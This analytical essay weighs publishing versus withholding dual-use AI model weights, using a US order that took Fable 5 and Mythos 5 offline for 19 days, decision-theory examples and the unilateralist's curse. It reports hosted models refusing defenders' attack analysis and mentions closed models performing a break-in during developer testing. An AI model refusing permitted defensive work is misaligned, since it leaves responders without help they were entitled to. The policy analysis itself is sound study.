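A less restricted hosted model might also have done the job. SC Media quotes Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, who had run into the same refusals and so kept using Opus 4.6, an older hosted model. Vetted access could also have worked if the provider had approved the investigators before the emergency. Hugging Face has hardware and AI engineers that a small hospital lacks. It also has an interest in open models because its platform distributes them.

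One investigation also cannot settle whether publishing GLM-5.2 made the world safer, since criminals can use the same weights. Closed models carried out this break-in while their developer was testing them, so keeping all model weights closed would not have prevented it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

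Anthropic received the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

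Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so American security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access too. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, American and foreign, when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline.

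Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that after the interruption, potential customers of American models, especially in Europe, saw a need for fallback options, and more American companies were talking about open models. But the strongest open models were Chinese, and Kahn notes that using them could damage a Western company's reputation and that the US government might forbid it. Such a ban could make a bank stop using a model it had already downloaded, even though the government could not delete the copy.

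The order shows that one government can disable a defensive tool in many countries at once. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout, so a customer with a second hosted supplier could keep working even without open weights. A second American supplier would not protect a European company against a broader American order, but a European supplier might.

A replacement model may also lack abilities that some defenders need. GLM-5.2 appeared four days after the shutdown and could find many of the same flaws as Mythos. But Kahn saw no indication that it could combine them into working exploits on its own, which was what made Mythos unusual. Defenders who only needed to find flaws lost less than those who needed to prove how dangerous those flaws were. Neither Anthropic nor Kahn mentions an attack that succeeded because defenders had lost access, so the effect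 of those 19 days on security is unknown.

### Choosing a second model

A hospital could use a hosted model every day and keep an open model from another developer in reserve, in case the hosted model refuses to analyse an attack or becomes unavailable. The hospital would need people who can run the spare model, and it should keep that model disconnected from patient records until it is needed, because every connected system gives attackers another way in.

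The hospital or its supplier can test separately whether the second model catches attacks that the first one misses. Nogueira and colleagues' method for comparing programs would work for detectors too. Suppose one detector misses 50 of 1,000 test attacks and the other misses 40. If their failures were unrelated, about two attacks would get past both (50 × 40 / 1,000), so the second would catch about 48 of the 50 that the first missed. If 30 attacks get past both, the second catches only 20 of the 50, and the hospital might do better to spend the money on a different kind of defence.

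## Choosing when the effect of openness is unknown

A developer that does not know whether publishing a dual-use model would make the world safer must still decide whether to publish it, and keeping it closed also carries risk. Much of the disagreement is about how to make that decision. A small example with invented numbers makes the possible decision rules easier to compare.

Suppose a developer looks five years ahead. If openness is safe, publishing the weights is worth 6 units a year more than keeping them closed. If it is unsafe, publishing still brings 6 units of benefit a year, but misuse does 16 units of damage, for a net loss of 10. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that openness is safe.

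### What a year's wait is worth

Publishing now is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 on average, and never publishing is worth zero, so a developer that had to choose today would publish. If it could instead wait a year, learn whether openness is safe, and publish only if it is, it would avoid the losses. Giving up the first year's benefits would reduce the gain from 30 to 24, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 on average.

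The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to delay an irreversible decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. If it preserves the forest, it can still clear it next year, but if it clears the forest, it cannot restore it after learning that the forest held valuable genetic information. Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping that choice open. In the developer's case, it is 16.8 − 6 = 10.8.

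Waiting is better here because the developer cannot recall the weights. If it could, its best choice would be to publish at once and withdraw the model after a year if openness proved unsafe. The expected value of that plan would be 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 18. A developer can be less cautious about launching a hosted service because it can withdraw the service later.

The more confident a developer is that openness is safe, the less reason it has to wait. If *p* is the chance that openness is safe, publishing now is worth 30*p* − 50(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 24*p*, so publishing now is better only when *p* is above about 89%. A developer that has promised to publish its model regardless of test results gets no benefit from waiting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes such promises for models that may be able to help create weapons of mass destruction.

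### When waiting stops paying

The developer may learn nothing during the year. It would then publish with the same odds as before but with only four years left, which is worth 4.8. The value is also 4.8 if another developer publishes equivalent weights at the end of the year. Waiting therefore brings 16.8 only if the developer learns the truth and nobody else publishes first. If the chance of both is *s*, waiting is worth 4.8 + 12*s*, which is more than 6 when *s* exceeds 10%. A three-month wait gives up less time, so it needs only about a 2% chance of success.

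Economists disagree about how people would learn that a technology is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a risky new technology one sector at a time. In the model, evidence of danger emerges over time, however few sectors use the technology. Suppose this evidence would take two years on average to appear if the technology were unsafe. An initial 30% estimate of the chance of danger would then fall to 21% after one year without such evidence, and to 9% after three. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once it is fairly sure of safety. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

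Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms may appear only when people use the technology, so a regulator who delays adoption would learn nothing about them. Gans finds that fast adoption is often best when people can reverse it, because it exposes problems sooner. When they cannot, partial adoption may be best.

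The same reasoning applies to the five-year example. Suppose the developer first publishes a smaller model that has a share *x* of the full model's effects and a chance *x* of revealing within a year that openness is unsafe. If no warning comes, the developer publishes the full model. This plan is worth 4.8 + 13.2*x* − 12*x*², which peaks at about 8.4 when *x* is 55%. That is better than publishing everything now or nothing for a year. OpenAI released GPT-2 in a similar way, but a small model may reveal nothing about dangers that only a large one creates. Hosting the full model would avoid that problem and keep the model under the developer's control, but it would not show what people would do with a private copy.

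Waiting can be pointless, even when the developer would learn a lot, if comparable open models are available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025. On questions about the practical skills needed for dangerous biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from anyone who could run those models. In cybersecurity, open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so a developer that waits a year should expect somebody else to publish a comparable model first.

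Closure can also do permanent damage. A few companies might gain power that nobody can later take from them, or maintainers might never build defences that depended on the model. Publishing now would be better if a year's closure did lasting harm worth more than 10.8 units, which is nearly two years of the benefits of safe openness. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered and acting late may cause permanent warming. Closure can also become a habit. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society which always favours its existing policy may never find out whether an alternative is better.

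A developer can defend waiting more easily if it says what it expects to learn and by when. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, cites earlier research for the similar condition that delay preserves a real option only if a meaningful decision remains to be made later.

### The most optimistic developer decides

The discussion so far has assumed that one developer decides. When several developers have similar models, such a model becomes public as soon as any one of them publishes its weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many releases even if every developer wants what is best for the world.

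Suppose publication would be harmful, and each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. As in Bostrom's argument about racing developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. Here, though, none of them has to be reckless or greedy, because the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic mistake. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. One of their historical cases is the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works when only four governments are thought to have known. They published the mechanism because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm.

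If the developers all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 10%, but if one developer published, all ten would.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies, the first of which is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. Developers may still disagree after sharing, and evidence about a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous to share.

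A second approach is for each developer to distrust its own optimism. Before publishing, it should ask whether publication would still look good if everyone else had decided against it. In one calculation, the true value of an action and each person's error in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. If two people can act, each should do so only if their own estimate is above 0.54. If four can, each estimate should be above 1.

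The third is to let the group decide, by following a law or holding a vote. If the ten developers voted and needed a majority to publish, at least six would have to be wrong for them to publish by mistake. The chance of that is about 1 in 6,800 if their errors are independent. Biology has a precedent for such restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 settled on guidelines.

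These remedies work least well between rival states. If American law stops American companies from publishing, Bostrom and colleagues' argument implies that the decision passes to whichever country most favours openness. A vote does not help if one country intends to publish whatever the result, and a country that suspects this of its rivals has little reason to share evidence or hold back. The motives are also worse than in Bostrom and colleagues' theoretical model, because publishing a strong AI model can bring a company customers and its country influence.

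Giving many parties a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten governments could each block a safe release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often brought progress. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the historical record may not support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

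Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why the curse often does little harm. A chemist who is too hopeful about a possible malaria drug can safely pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and expects future AI to involve all three. Publishing model weights fits this description well, since no later trial can stop a mistaken release from reaching the public.

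### Three rules, one example

The expected-value rule, used so far, is to choose the option with the best average result. The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The least-regret rule, or minimax regret, is to work out how far each option could fall short of what would have been best in hindsight, and choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

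| Choice | Openness is safe | Openness is unsafe | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +30 | −50 | 6 | 50 |
| Wait a year, publish only if safe | +24 | 0 | 16.8 | 6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

All three rules support waiting a year if that will reveal whether openness is safe. Under the worst-case rule, waiting ties with never publishing, but it does better if openness turns out to be safe. People who disagree about the right attitude to risk can therefore still agree to wait for a test that is likely to be informative.

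If no such test exists, the middle row no longer applies. The expected-value rule then favours publishing the weights, while the other two rules favour keeping them closed.

Expected value depends on a probability that may be little more than a guess. If a developer cannot learn more by waiting, publishing is better only if openness is at least 62.5% likely to be safe, so lowering the estimate from 70% to 60% reverses the decision. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recommends checking whether the answer is the same across the whole range of plausible values. For example, if the chance of safety is between 50% and 80%, a developer that can learn the truth in a year should wait, because the whole range is below the 89% at which publishing immediately becomes better. The check doesn't settle the choice for a developer that cannot learn anything, because the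 range includes values on both sides of 62.5%.

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which disasters people include. If permanent closure could let a few firms or governments dominate everyone else, a loss of 60 units, the worst case would be worse under closure and the rule would favour publishing. Sunstein, a law professor, warns that avoiding one worst case can create new risks or mean giving up very large benefits.

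According to Sunstein's summary, the philosopher John Rawls thought the worst-case rule suitable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. Publishing a model that could help design a pandemic virus comes close to meeting all three conditions if vaccine researchers can use the model through a hosted service. Most cyber models do not meet the second condition, because maintainers and hospitals could gain a lot from having them.

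### When a mixture beats a single policy

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a fatal disease that infects everyone in a community. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is deadly. If everyone gets the same treatment, either all survive or all die, whereas giving each treatment to half the community ensures that half survive. Manski considers either choice reasonable, but the case for splitting is stronger if some people fall ill later, because doctors can learn from the first group.

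In an earlier paper, *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), Manski reports that the least-regret rule always leads to a mixture when nobody knows which policy is best, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently. Suppose the developer in the example could open a share *x* of its models and could learn nothing by waiting. Its regret would be 30(1 − *x*) if openness is safe and 50*x* if it is not. The rule would set *x* at 37.5%, which makes the larger of these two regrets as small as possible.

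A developer cannot publish 37.5% of one model's weights, or give the weights to 37.5% of the world and expect them not to spread. Releasing them to anyone risks the entire irreversible loss, which acts like one of Manski's large fixed costs. A mixture of open and closed release has to divide models, abilities or users so that the harm stays within the open part. If one published model could cause a pandemic, keeping nine others closed would not limit the loss.

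**Different rules for cyber and biology.** If the possible loss in the example were 5,000 instead of 50, the least-regret share would fall from 37.5% to 0.6%. Biology differs from most cybersecurity in roughly this way, because the possible loss is much larger. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a government that can't tailor its rules to every sector can still do good by banning the technology where it could do the most harm, until the risk is low enough. For AI models, this could mean publishing weights without detailed virology knowledge, which is easier to leave out than hacking skills.

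Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects governments to act after a first small disaster, so he instead argues that campaigners should save their influence for dangers where that would be too late. He counts AI takeover among these, but not hacking or bioterrorism.

**Open defensive tools beside closed general models.** A company can publish a tool that checks patches or recognises malicious files while keeping the general model it came from closed. Attackers can study such a tool to learn how to evade it, but they cannot easily make it plan an intrusion. Tools that find flaws are a harder case, because attackers can use them as well as defenders. Özcan and colleagues mention Guardian, a commercial scanner that has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open models, and want critical public services to be able to afford such tools. They also suggest that companies committed to openness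 could help people use existing open models responsibly instead of always releasing stronger ones.

**A fallback for emergencies.** Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a spare model on their own machines. Commey points out that this model need not be a published one. Commey also suggests an emergency mode, in which the provider of a hosted model relaxes its filters for identified responders working on a particular case, keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter, and reviews the work afterwards. This would spare a small hospital the expense of running a model, but it fails if the provider is offline. Some governments already worry about depending on vendors. A US national-security memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling critical systems.

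A mixture of release policies is worse than a single policy if one part undermines another. A company gains little by keeping its general model closed if a tool it publishes has most of the same abilities, or if competitors can distil the closed model through an unrestricted service.

### Defences in place and defences on paper

Good defences outside the developer's control, such as prompt software repairs and DNA screening, can justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. In the five-year example, suppose these defences would prevent half of the 16 units of yearly damage. An unsafe release would then cause a net loss of 2 units a year instead of 10. Over five years, publishing now would be worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 18, more than the 16.8 from waiting.

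This result depends on the defences not failing together. If there were a one-in-four chance that a shared flaw would disable all of them for the whole five years, publishing now would be worth only 15, and waiting would again be better. A developer relying on outside defences therefore needs evidence that those defences work on different principles, and that testers have tried them together against an attacker who has the weights and can choose the method.

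Defences that do not exist yet are a much weaker reason to publish. Suppose new defences are due in two years and would make openness safe. If they were certain to arrive on time, publishing now would be worth 20.4. Waiting a year to learn whether openness is already safe, and withholding the weights until the defences arrive if it is not, would be worth 22.2. If the defences had only a 50% chance of ever arriving, publishing now would be worth 13.2 and waiting would be worth 19.5. Even a confident forecast of better defences is therefore a reason to plan a later release, unless substitutes or the lasting harms of closure have already made waiting pointless.

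Counting on future defences is least prudent in biology, where air filters, vaccine factories and emergency approval procedures take years to put in place. Some cybersecurity defences can arrive within weeks, but announcing a defence does not protect anyone. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that will check flaws found with AI and pass them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.
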